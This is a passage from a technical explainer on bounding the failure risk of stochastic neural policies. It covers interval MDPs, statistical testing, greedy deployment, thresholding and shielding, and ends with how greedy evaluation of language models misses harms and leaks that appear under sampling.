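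highest probability of action i = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + sum of exp(lⱼ) over the other actions j)

The lowest probability uses lᵢ and the other actions' uⱼ. (For the other actions, the formula printed in the paper has one minus the lowest score instead of the lowest score, apparently a misprint.)

At the crossing, the scores were about 1.95, 0.69 and 0. If each can vary by 0.2 in either direction, the probability of going ahead lies between 61.0% and 77.7%, that of waiting between 14.4% and 27.2%, and that of turning left between 6.9% and 14.2%. These intervals may be wider than necessary because the formula combines extreme scores that may occur at different positions. If all three scores rise by the same amount, for example, the probabilities don't change.

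An interval MDP gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability instead of an exact one. To find the maximum risk, the solver uses the worst probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. Here it sets the left turn to its maximum of 14.2% and going ahead to its minimum of 61.0%, which leaves 24.8% for waiting. Half of all left turns end in a collision, so the upper bound on the risk for one decision is 7.1%, compared with an exact risk of 5% at the original position. If a robot that waits stays in the region, the bound for two decisions is 0.071 + 0.248 × 0.071, or 8.9%.

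In a larger problem, the verifier applies the environment's equations to a whole region of states, once for each action, and encloses the results in new regions. It repeats this until the horizon. If any state in a region counts as a failure, the whole region does.

### Splitting regions that are too wide

If a region is large, the solver can assume the robot is at the region's worst position at every decision, even if the robot can't stay at that position. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions where the probability of a fatal action is 0.1%, then ten where it is 2%. Its risk is 1 − 0.999¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 19%. If one region covers all twenty decisions, the solver can use 2% for each, which raises the upper bound on the risk to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

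Bacci and Parker therefore split a region when the gap between an action's lowest and highest probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They sample states from the region and use an entropy-based measure to find the boundary that best separates states where the action has a high probability from states where it has a low one. The interval MDP then contains one choice for each part, and the solver takes the worst.

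Marzari and colleagues note that splitting can require an exponential number of calls to the network verifier in the worst case. They also observe that enclosing the reachable states step by step becomes more conservative as the horizon grows, because each enclosure adds states that the system cannot reach and the next step starts from all of them.

### Why the limit is sound

The central theorem states that for any state s in a region R, the policy's probability of failing within k steps from s is at most the maximum probability that the interval MDP gives for R.

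The proof is by induction on k. With no steps left, the true probability is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. If s is a failure, R also counts as a failure, so its value is 1. For the induction step, each action leads from s to a state inside one of the new regions, and by assumption that region's value is at least the true risk with k − 1 steps left. The policy's actual action probabilities at s lie within the intervals, so they are among the combinations the solver maximises over, and its result is at least the true risk.

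The theorem can show that a requirement is met, but not that it is violated. If the risk must be at most 5%, an upper limit of 4% proves that the requirement is met. A limit of 60% does not prove a violation, because the excess may come entirely from wide intervals.

### What the method achieved

Bacci and Parker used PPO to train policies for three control problems: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, adjusting a car's speed to avoid hitting the car ahead, and keeping a pendulum upright. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons.

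| Problem | Horizon | Lowest upper limit on failure | Approximate time for that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small range of starting speeds | 20 steps | 0.0 | 1 minute |
| Bouncing ball, larger range | 20 steps | 0.0 | half an hour |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 steps | 0.03 | 2.5 hours |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 steps | 0.06 | just over an hour |

The printed 0.0 may be rounded, because for a softmax policy a limit of exactly zero would mean that no sequence of actions can fail within 20 steps.

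The limits depended heavily on the settings. For the ball with the larger range, rectangular regions gave a limit of 0.63 when the tool saved time by merging new regions into larger ones it had already explored. Without merging, the limit fell to 0.006, but the run took about three times as long. The policy was the same in both runs, so it is worth trying finer regions before concluding from a high limit that a policy is unsafe.

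These are short horizons and small networks, and Gross and Spieker point out that earlier methods scale poorly with the number of layers and neurons.

### Training the policy on regions

Another way to get narrow intervals is to design the policy so that its probabilities cannot vary within a region. Zhang proposed dividing the continuous state space into a finite set of abstract states and then training the network on those (*Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*). Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to policies that sample their actions (*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, 2025).

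Yang and colleagues give the network the region that the system is in, which they call a decision unit, instead of the exact state. All states in a unit therefore have the same action probabilities, and the verifier can find them by evaluating the network once per unit, without a mixed-integer program. Some uncertainty remains, because two states in the same unit can move to different units after the same action. Yang and colleagues build an MDP that covers these possibilities and compute two types of upper bound on the probability of becoming unsafe. They also reuse abstract states to keep the model small. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the previous state-of-the-art method, with less computation.

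The approach cannot check an existing network that reads exact states, because rounding that network's inputs would produce a new policy, which might perform worse. The developer has to choose the units before training, and the deployed system has to use the same ones. The reported improvement also partly reflects a difference between policies, since a network trained on units behaves differently from one trained on exact states.

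### A 2026 method for unlimited horizons

Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, removed the limit on the number of steps and gave a lower bound on the risk as well as an upper one. But their method assumes that the policy picks a single action in each state and that the probabilities come from the environment. They contrast this with the work of Bacci and Parker and of Yang and colleagues, in which only the policy is random.

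The method groups states by whether they satisfy conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. It computes the highest failure probability in the grouped model, which is an upper limit on the real one, then checks whether real states could produce the runs that give this probability. If they could not, the method adds a condition that separates the wrongly grouped states and repeats the computation. If they could, those runs provide a lower limit. The user can therefore tell whether a high upper limit reflects a real risk.

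In tests with versions of three planning problems, the tool completed its analysis on 16 of 32 instances within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it took about two hours to show that the worst-case risk of putting too many blocks on the table was between 17% and 19%. For all four policies in a transport problem, the interval for the risk was still 10% to 100% when the tool reached its resource limits. Of the general-purpose model checkers tested, including Storm and PRISM, only Storm solved any instance, and it solved just one.

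Vinzent and colleagues trained their networks with deep Q-learning, which normally produces a policy that acts greedily in use, so their assumption fits these networks. Someone who applied the tool to the most probable actions of a PPO network and then deployed the network with sampling would again have verified a different policy from the one deployed. The model could include the random deviations of an ε-greedy policy, however, because their probabilities are fixed. On the cliff-walking grid, for example, the action "right" could move the robot right with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025. Softmax probabilities change from state to state with the network's scores, so a fixed table cannot represent them.

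### Allowing every action and taking the worst case

A coarser option is to ignore the action probabilities and allow any choice of action in the support. The maximum failure probability over these choices is an upper bound on the sampled policy's failure probability. This is equivalent to setting every interval in the interval MDP to [0, 1].

For a softmax policy without a mask, this limit is Pmax, so the verifier does not need the network. Most of the saving comes from leaving out the network. Dropping probabilities saves little by itself. Vinzent and colleagues found that building their grouped model with random outcomes took only slightly longer than building it with those outcomes left to free choice.

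The table shows how the limit at the crossing loosens as the verifier uses less information about the policy. The interval figures again assume that each score varies by up to 0.2.

| Information used about the policy | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities at one position | 5% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.25% |
| Intervals for all three actions | 7.1% | 8.9% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
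| Only the maximum for the left turn | 7.1% | 13.2% | 18.4% | 50% |
| None; any action allowed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The values in the third row are high over a long horizon because the opponent can make the robot wait whenever it does not turn left, so the robot keeps drawing actions until it turns left. A limit on the probability of the dangerous action alone is therefore useful only if the horizon is short or the verifier can also show that the run ends soon.

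The worst case was 1.0 in all four comparisons by Gross and Spieker, which is too pessimistic to use for a requirement that limits failure. The worst case is still worth calculating first when that takes little compute, because no further analysis is needed if it meets the requirement. The resulting proof also holds after retraining or a change of temperature, as long as the environment and the available actions stay the same. An action mask can make the worst case much more likely to meet the requirement by removing the most dangerous actions from the support.

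### Running the policy and counting failures

Statistical testing needs no model of the network. The tester runs the complete system as deployed, including its temperature, mask and fallback, and records whether each run fails. The network can have any size and can store earlier observations, because the test uses only the outcome of each run.

Suppose the true failure probability is p and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so high that this chance is below 5%, a clean test would be a surprising result. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance is exactly 5%:

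(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 runs without a failure, the limit is 0.99%, and 3/n gives 1%.

The 95% refers to the test procedure, so if the true risk is above 1%, at most about one test in twenty will produce 300 clean runs and lead the tester to a false conclusion. The limit is about 4.7/n after one failure in n runs and about 6.3/n after two. One failure in 300 runs therefore gives a limit of about 1.6%.

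A few errors can invalidate the calculation:

- Runs with the same random seed and starting state may be copies of each other. Three hundred copies count as one run.
- The tester must fix the number of runs in advance. Restarting the count after each failure until a clean series appears will eventually "prove" almost any limit.
- Testing many policies and keeping the one that passes has a similar effect. If 20 policies each have a risk of 1%, the probability that at least one of them completes 300 clean runs is 63%. Dividing the permitted error of 5% by 20 solves this, but each policy then needs about 600 clean runs.
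- Each run must cover the whole horizon. A test of 100 decisions per run provides no limit for a system that makes 10,000.

### The cost of rare failures

The number of clean runs needed grows in inverse proportion to the limit. Showing a risk below 1% takes 299 runs, below 0.1% about 3,000, and below one in a million about 3 million. If a run takes ten minutes, 3 million runs would take one robot 57 years. A fast simulator can make this feasible, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

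These numbers are minimums, because even a good policy can fail during the test. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure, so a zero-failure test for a 1% limit would usually reject it. With 3,000 runs, the tester can accept up to 20 failures at the same level of confidence, and the policy passes about 92% of the time. Planning for more runs than the zero-failure formula requires is therefore sensible.

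Unlike a model checker, a test cannot prove that failure is impossible. A policy that breaks a machine once in a million runs will almost always complete 3,000 runs without breaking it.

### Only the sampled conditions count

The interval MDP gives a limit on the risk for every state in the starting region. A statistical limit applies to the average risk over the test conditions, so it can hide a high risk in some of them. Suppose a delivery robot fails in 20% of runs in fog and never otherwise, and 1% of the test runs take place in fog. Its overall risk is 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of completing 300 clean runs. If the owner then moves it to a harbour where a third of the runs are in fog, its risk rises to almost 7%. The test result was correct for the original mix of weather but does not apply to the harbour. A tester who knows that fog matters can test 300 foggy runs separately.

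More elaborate statistical methods also depend on their samples. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampled runs to build barrier certificates, functions that mark out a safe part of the state space. The resulting bounds on the probability of a violation hold with a chosen confidence for the policy at a particular point in training and the starting states that occur at that point. The bounds are hard to tighten where the agent has rarely explored. Further training changes both the policy and its runs, so the certificates would have to be recomputed.

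Sampling can also make it possible to analyse policies for which the exact chain cannot be built, such as recurrent networks. Existing tools for these networks often allow for memory contents that never occur in use, which makes their results too pessimistic. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) run the policy to find out which contents do occur, then estimate how often the network behaves in an undesired way and attach a statistical error bound. How the policy chose its actions in those runs also matters, because greedy and sampled actions can produce different histories and therefore different memory contents.

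### Choosing a route

| Route | What must be known | What it guarantees | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | The network's weights and the environment's equations | An upper limit for every state in the starting region, within k steps | Steeply with network size, number of state variables and horizon |
| Abstract training | The environment's equations; the developer must train and deploy the policy on regions | The same kind of limit, but only for a policy trained this way | With the number of regions and the horizon; much less with network size |
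| Worst case over the support | The environment and the available actions; no weights for an unmasked softmax policy | An upper limit for every policy with that support | With the size of the environment's model; not with network size |
| Statistical testing | No weights or equations, but the ability to run the deployed system under realistic conditions | An upper limit at a chosen confidence, averaged over the tested conditions | About 3 divided by the required limit, times the length of a run |

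It often helps to run a few hundred tests before attempting an abstraction. If 30 of 300 runs fail and the requirement allows a failure probability of at most 5%, the policy almost certainly violates the requirement under the tested conditions, and refining the regions will not produce a proof. If no run fails but the interval MDP gives a limit of 60%, the regions may be too coarse, or the policy may be dangerous from a few starting states that the tests rarely include. The verifier can distinguish these two cases by starting new runs from the region with the highest limit.

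## Changing the deployed policy so that the proof applies

The methods so far try to assess the deployed policy's risk without changing the policy. A developer can instead change how the system chooses its actions so that a proof covers them. The warehouse robot could always take its top-ranked action, exclude improbable actions such as the left turn, or keep sampling with a shield that blocks left turns. The greedy proof carries over unchanged only with the first option. The other two require a new check, which for the shield concerns the environment rather than the network.

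### Deploying the greedy policy

If the deployed system is changed to always take the most probable action, the proof for the greedy policy applies to it directly. This usually means changing a single setting. The system's performance after the change is uncertain, because the policy was trained, and often tested, with sampled actions.

Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, studied this switch from a stochastic policy to a deterministic one for continuous actions such as steering angles. They describe it as common practice, because random controllers are often not reliable, safe or traceable enough for industrial plants or autonomous cars. In their model, a deterministic policy proposes an action and training adds random noise to it. The noise has mean zero, does not depend on the state, and has a typical size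 σ in each of the action's d dimensions. Removing the noise leaves the deterministic policy.

Their main bound limits how much the expected score can change at that moment:

|score without noise − score with noise| ≤ L × √d × σ

L measures how sensitive the score is to the actions. It is the sum, over all decisions in the run, of the largest change in expected score per unit of change in the action. For any sequence of noise, the score changes by at most the sum of each decision's sensitivity times the size of its noise. The average size of the noise is at most √d × σ, which gives the bound.

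Suppose a robot sets its speed and steering 100 times per run, and changing the action at one decision changes the expected score by at most 0.2 points per unit of distance between the old and new action. Then L is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and d is 2 because there are two settings. With σ = 0.05, switching off the noise changes the expected score by at most L × √d × σ, or 1.4 points. Montenegro and colleagues also prove that the best noisy policy, deployed without its noise, scores at most twice this amount below the best deterministic policy, and they construct a case in which it loses at least 0.28 × L × √d × σ. A better proof could therefore improve the constant but not the dependence on the noise.

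The bound is only useful if L is moderate. If a steering change of 0.01 can turn a safe run into a fall that loses 100 points, the sensitivity at that decision is at least 10,000. L is finite if the reward and the logarithm of the transition probability change at a limited rate with the action. This condition is demanding, because any next state that is possible after one action must be possible after every other. It fails, for example, if each steering angle leads to a different position with certainty.

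Less noise makes the bound smaller, but it also makes learning harder, since training can slow down or get stuck at a poor policy. In theory, halving the permitted error at a fixed noise level takes eight times as many training runs, and the error caused by the noise remains. Removing that error too requires shrinking the noise along with the permitted error. Halving the permitted error then takes 128 times as many runs, or 32 times under stronger smoothness conditions. These results assume that training has no stopping points much worse than the best policy and that the noise level stays fixed during training, whereas many developers let the algorithm learn it. Montenegro and colleagues present the theory as evidence that training can reach the best deterministic policy, not as a method for setting σ.

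They also tested the trade-off on three simulated movement tasks, Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah, with noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between the noisy and deterministic scores grew with the noise. When the noise was added to the actions, the best deterministic policy came from a variance of 1 for Swimmer and 10 for the other two. A developer who plans to deploy without noise should compare noise levels by the deterministic policy's score, because the training score measures the noisy policy.

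### Cost limits and discrete actions

A policy may also have to keep its average costs within limits, and switching off the noise changes these costs as well. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extend the theory to this case. Their training method gives each limit a price and minimises the main cost plus each price times the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit. Switching off the noise changes this total by at most

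(1 + sum of the prices) × L × √d × σ

where L is now the largest sensitivity among the main cost and the limited ones. The factor in front arises because the main cost and each limited cost can shift by up to L × √d × σ. In their CostSwimmer study, the gaps in performance and cost between the noisy and the deterministic policy also grew with the noise.

The bound on each cost can serve as a safety margin. If a cost may average at most 25 and its bound is 1.4, a noisy policy with an average cost of 23.6 or less will still meet the limit after the switch. For small noise, the curvature bound by Rownak and colleagues can allow a smaller margin because it shrinks with σ² instead of σ. But it requires a limit on how sharply the cost curves.

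Neither of the two papers by Montenegro's group covers a softmax choice among discrete actions. Their bounds depend on how far the noise moves an action, and discrete actions such as "go ahead" and "turn left" are not separated by small distances. The closest equivalent of σ is the temperature. At the warehouse crossing, the non-greedy probability is 30% at a temperature of 1, about 9% at 0.5 and 0.7% at 0.25, so the sampled policy approaches the greedy one. The transfer bound then limits the difference in performance as well as in risk, but it does not show whether training a softmax policy tends to produce a good greedy policy. The 2024 paper answers that question only for added noise.

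For discrete actions, the developer therefore has to measure the greedy policy's performance separately. The greedy version of the warehouse robot waits at the crossing forever, so a proof that it never collides would be correct but useless to the warehouse. If the task needs randomness, for example against an opponent who adapts, the greedy policy is the wrong one to deploy even when it is safe.

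### Removing improbable actions

A milder change keeps some randomness but removes the least probable actions. *Strategy Purification and Thresholding* (Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh, 2012) calls this thresholding. The software sets every probability below a chosen threshold to zero, then divides the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1.

A threshold of 0.15 removes the left turn from the robot's options at the crossing. The probability of going ahead becomes 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78, the probability of waiting becomes 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22, and a collision is impossible. A threshold of 0.25 would also remove waiting and leave the greedy policy. A threshold of 0.05 would remove nothing.

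The threshold also needs an upper limit. If four actions have a probability of 0.25 each, a threshold of 0.3 removes all of them and the software has to divide by zero. The most probable of n actions has a probability of at least 1/n, so a threshold of 1/n or less leaves at least one action. A higher threshold needs an extra rule, such as always keeping the top-ranked action.

The greedy proof does not cover the new policy, because the robot can still wait. Which check the developer has to run depends on the requirement:

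- To show that failure is impossible, the verifier builds a model with every surviving action and searches it for a path to failure.
- To show that the risk stays below a limit, the verifier builds the Markov chain again with the new probabilities and recomputes the risk.

Both checks can take much less computation than they would for the full softmax policy. At most six actions can each have a probability of 0.15 or more, so a threshold of 0.15 would reduce the 63 affordable combinations in Gross's bridge study to six or fewer in each state. States that could be reached only through the removed actions also drop out of the model.

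Raising the robot's temperature from 1 to 2 increases the left turn's probability to 19.8%, which is above the threshold, and collisions become possible again. Retraining can have the same effect, so the developer has to repeat the check after either change.

If the state is continuous, the verifier also has to check whether each action's probability stays above or below the threshold throughout a region. In the earlier example, where each score could vary by 0.2, the probability of turning left stayed between 6.9% and 14.2%. A threshold of 15% removes that action everywhere in the region, which proves that the robot cannot turn left there. The probability of waiting ranged from 14.4% to 27.2%, so the verifier has to allow for waiting being removed at some positions and kept at others.

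Thresholding removes improbable actions even if they are safe, which can increase the risk. Suppose a robot goes ahead safely with probability 0.6, turns left with probability 0.25 and turns back safely with probability 0.15, and each action ends the run. Half of the left turns end in a collision, so the risk of collision is 12.5%. A threshold of 0.2 removes turning back, which raises the left turn's probability to 0.25 / 0.85 and the risk to 14.7%.

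### Evidence from poker

Poker programs provide evidence on what happens to performance when a strategy becomes less random. Ganzfried and colleagues compared thresholding with purification, which keeps only the most probable action, as the last step before a program plays its solution of a simplified game in the full one. (If several actions tie for first place, purification picks among them at random, so a purified strategy is not always deterministic.)

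In the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the Carnegie Mellon team entered two programs that differed only in this last step. One used purification and the other used a threshold of 0.15. The purified program won its division, beat the other in direct play, and did better against all but one of their common opponents.

The team also tested 24 strategies for Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, against an opponent who played optimally. Purification improved 19 of them and worsened the other five, all of which used the crudest simplification of the cards.

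Worst-case results were less consistent. Ganzfried and colleagues measured how much each of two programs for another form of poker would lose, relative to optimal play, against an opponent who knew the program's whole strategy. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand.

| Probabilities removed | GS6 | Hyperborean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 463.6 | 235.2 |
| Below 0.05 | 326.1 | 243.7 |
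| Below 0.15 | 318.5 | 258.5 |
| Below 0.25 | 335.0 | 277.8 |
| All but the highest | 349.9 | 437.2 |

Purification made GS6 harder to exploit but nearly doubled Hyperborean's worst-case loss. The paper's suggested explanation is that Hyperborean used a finer simplification, so its low probabilities were more meaningful.

They also prove that purification can help or hurt by any amount. In their example, a player has two moves, U and D, and the simplified game leaves out one of the opponent's moves. Solving the simplified game gives a mixed strategy that plays U with probability 1/3 and D with probability 2/3. In the full game, the opponent uses the missing move, and the player loses 31 points after U and 1 point after D. The mixed strategy loses 11 points on average, and the purified one, which always plays D, loses 1. If the losses were instead 1 point after U and 16 after D, the mixed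 strategy would still lose 11 points on average, but the purified one would lose 16.

According to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), there is still relatively little theory to explain why these methods work so often. The poker results give a verifier a reason to try a less random policy, since it may also perform better. That policy still needs to be checked, and the results measure winnings, which do not show whether the removed actions were the dangerous ones.

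### Shielding every sampled action

A shield selects actions by their consequences. Gross gives the rule in his sepsis study for a type called post-shielding, in which the policy chooses first and the shield checks the choice:

executed action = the policy's action, if it is in the safe set for the current state; otherwise, a replacement from the safe set

He writes the rule for a deterministic policy, but it also works for a sampled one if the shield checks every draw. At the crossing, the safe set contains going ahead and waiting. If the shield replaces each left turn with a wait, the robot goes ahead with probability 0.7, waits with probability 0.3 and never collides. If the shield instead redraws from the policy until the action is safe, the probabilities are 0.78 and 0.22, the same as with the threshold of 0.15.

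The safe sets have to take later decisions into account. A shield that only checks whether the next state is a collision could let the robot into a narrow aisle where every further action ends in a collision. To avoid this, the developer starts with all states that are not failures and removes each state in which every action might lead to a failure or to a state already removed. The developer repeats this until no more states are removed. An action is then safe if all its possible outcomes lie in the remaining states.

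If the robot starts in one of the remaining states, it has a safe action available. The shield executes only safe actions, so the next state is also one of the remaining states, and the same holds at every later decision. This guarantee does not depend on the policy's probabilities, so it holds for greedy actions, for any temperature, and for a retrained or even an untrained network.

The shield depends on the model of the environment. If forklifts sometimes cross the spot where the robot waits and the model leaves them out, the shield will allow a dangerous wait. The shield also needs the true state as input, so a faulty position sensor can make it check the wrong set of actions.

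In some environments, no action is completely safe. If going ahead carried a risk of one in a million, the safe set at the crossing would contain only waiting, and the robot would never deliver anything. A developer can then allow actions with a small risk, but these risks add up over a run.

A shield also changes how likely the system is to complete its task, and neither the greedy result nor the unshielded chain gives the new probability. To compute it, one rebuilds the chain with the shield applied, adding the probability of each blocked action to that of the action that replaces it.

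### What the sepsis study verified

Gross used a shield to train a policy for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model, based on about 17,000 patient records, has 717 states and 25 actions, each a combination of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Because some patients die under every policy, the shield could not rule out death. Instead, it permitted only the actions with the best achievable chance of survival. If the policy chose any other action, the shield replaced it with a random permitted one.

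The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy and then trained for 25,000 episodes with PPO behind the shield. COOL-MC computed a survival probability of 0.8751 for the resulting policy, which equals the maximum over all policies.

The shield acted during training, but COOL-MC built the verified chain from the trained policy's own actions, without the shield. The deterministic policy therefore reaches the survival probability of 0.8751 in this model without the shield. The same network could choose worse treatments if it were deployed with sampling and no shield. The study gives no survival probability for that policy, only a lower limit of 0.633, which is the minimum over all policies.

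If the policy sampled its actions under the same shield, the survival probability would again be 0.8751, provided that every run eventually ends in survival or death. Each permitted action preserves the best achievable chance of survival on average, so it doesn't matter which one the policy draws. However, the developer has to solve the full MDP to find the permitted actions. That was possible with 717 states, but it isn't in the large models for which developers most need a trained policy.

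The example also shows that a shield depends on its model. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross warns that changes in clinical practice may limit their relevance. A shield would enforce whatever is optimal in the model built from these records, even if it is wrong for today's patients. Gross also repeats the benchmark's warning against using the model to guide medical practice.

### Choosing a change and checking that it took effect

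At the warehouse crossing, all three changes make a collision impossible:

| Deployed rule | Ahead | Wait | Left | Eventual collision | Average decisions at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sampling | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold of 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 |
| Shield that replaces left turns with waits | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 |

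Deploying the greedy policy should be the default if it performs well enough in tests, since it needs no new proof or component. If the system has to stay random, a shield is preferable wherever the developer can model the danger reliably and a safe action always exists, because its guarantee still holds after the policy is retrained. Thresholding is better where the policy has to stay random but a shield would block too much, provided that the developer has the resources to verify the policy again after each update. Thresholding can also reduce how often a shield has to intervene, because the policy proposes fewer unsafe actions.

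The proof applies only if the running system uses the change the developer chose. Ordinary logs can confirm a greedy rule fairly quickly, but they are weaker evidence for the other two changes. If a faulty threshold still allowed the left turn with probability 0.1, 50 decisions at the crossing would almost certainly reveal it, but an action with probability 0.001 would not appear in about 95% of such tests. A better test is to give the action-selection code a fixed list of scores and inspect the probabilities it produces.

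To test a shield, the tester can replace the policy in a simulator with one designed to propose unsafe actions, and record which actions reach the motors. Watching a well-trained policy is not enough, because the system behaves the same with the shield switched off until the policy proposes something unsafe.

The order of the components also matters. In the bridge study, if a plan exceeds the budget, a fallback replaces it with doing nothing. If such a fallback runs after the shield, it can replace a safe action with an unsafe one, so the shield has to come last or also check the fallback's output. The developer should repeat these tests after every software update, since an update can restore the library's default of sampling even if the network is unchanged.

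## Language models tested greedily and deployed with sampling

A language model is also a stochastic policy. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and softmax gives every token in a vocabulary of thousands a positive probability. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* that most applications sample text from these probabilities, whereas most evaluations use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. The policy that is tested therefore differs from the one that is deployed, even though both use the same weights.

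### Temperature and whole answers

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the usual formula for sampling at temperature T, where yᵢ is the network's score for token i:

probability of token i = exp(yᵢ / T) / (sum of exp(yⱼ / T) over all tokens j)

At T = 1, these are the network's unmodified probabilities. As with the warehouse robot, lower temperatures make the top-ranked choice more likely, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding. Many systems also use top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

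The greedy answer need not be the most probable answer as a whole. Suppose a shop's chatbot replies to a question about returns with two tokens:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask (0.6) | staff (0.5) | 0.30 |
| Ask (0.6) | online (0.3) | 0.18 |
| Ask (0.6) | later (0.2) | 0.12 |
| Refund (0.4) | guaranteed (0.9) | 0.36 |
| Refund (0.4) | refused (0.1) | 0.04 |

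Greedy decoding picks "Ask" and then "staff". It never produces the most probable answer, "Refund guaranteed", because that answer's first token ranks second. If the shop doesn't guarantee refunds, the chatbot passes the greedy test but makes a false promise in 36% of conversations when deployed with sampling. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 30%, and 0.2 reduces it to 12%.

The longer the answer, the less likely sampling is to produce the greedy text. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 at each of 500 steps, a sampled answer matches the greedy one less than 1% of the time, so the transfer bound is almost useless here. Most of the other answers may be harmless rewordings, but testing the greedy text cannot confirm that.

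### One output cannot show a rate

Most evaluations of language models test chosen prompts, so they prove nothing about other prompts. With greedy decoding, they also test only one output per prompt. An evaluator can see whether that output is harmful, but not how often the model would produce a harmful one when sampled. Repeating the run should give the same text, so it would not help measure that rate.

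Suppose a model deployed with sampling has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to each query. Over a million queries, users would receive about 1,000 harmful answers. An evaluator who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. If none of the greedy answers is harmful, an evaluator who tested the same queries greedily would see none, however many times they repeated the test.

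### Forgotten information that returns

Unlearning research shows how much greedy testing can miss. Unlearning means training a model to forget particular information, such as private data, without retraining it from scratch.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. When they sampled answers instead, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Because this is an upper limit, the share of questions with a leak probability above 10% may be smaller.

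For scores that measure partial leaks, Scholten and colleagues use a different limit. With n sampled answers and a permitted error of α, the probability that an answer leaks more than a fraction x of the information is at most

share of sampled answers that leak more than x + √(ln(1/α) / (2n))

With 1,024 answers and a permitted error of 5%, the added margin is 3.8 percentage points. This margin holds for every value of x at once, but it is too wide to demonstrate a very small risk. If each answer were scored only as leaking or not, 1,024 answers without a leak would give an upper limit of about 0.3% on the probability of a leak.

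They also sampled 1,024 answers to a question from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Some unlearning methods had identical greedy scores but very different spreads of sampled scores. Across the dataset, the greedy score matched the sampled average for two methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference. Greedy testing therefore measured their average leakage accurately, though individual answers still varied considerably.

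The problem extends beyond unlearning. For three models, Scholten and colleagues compared the greedy answer to a harmful request with 1,024 sampled answers. Each time, the sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy one. The models were small, and the results apply only to the prompts tested.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) explains how sampling can reveal a secret that greedy decoding does not. Greedy decoding may always suppress the first sensitive token, but if sampling draws it, the model assigns much higher probability to the sensitive tokens that follow and is likely to output the rest of the secret. Drawing "refund" has the same effect in the chatbot example.

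Their measure, leak@k, is the expected leakage of the worst of k sampled answers. If each answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability p, leak@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, the chance of at least one leak is 47% in 64 answers and 72% in 128. To estimate leak@k reliably, they sample more than k answers and average the worst leakage over all possible groups of k. For example, if 2 of 200 answers leak, 54% of the groups of 64 contain a leak.

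Across TOFU and two other benchmarks, leakage rose sharply with k in almost all settings. One question was about the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The greedy outputs of three unlearned models were unrelated to the question, but at a temperature of only 0.2, each model gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 answers.

This example also shows that worst-case scores can count lucky guesses as memorized information. A comparison model labelled "Retrain" also produced 669. In such benchmarks, that label normally means a model trained without the information. A number so close to 666 is easy to guess, so an evaluator who looks at the worst of many answers needs such a comparison to distinguish memorized answers from guesses.

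Both groups propose remedies. Scholten and colleagues train the model to be less random on the topics it should forget, then switch to temperature zero when its average confidence is high. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this reduces the variety of answers. They instead sample the model repeatedly during training and train it against the worst leaks they find. On TOFU, this left almost no leakage in 128 sampled answers.

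### When greedy scores flatter a model

Greedy tests can also overstate what a deployed model can do. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy scores with the average score of 16 to 128 sampled runs at temperature 1:

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy score | Average sampled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Llama-3-8B | 58.5 | 31.8 |
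| HumanEval (programming) | GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | Llama-3-8B | 47.8 | 50.7 |
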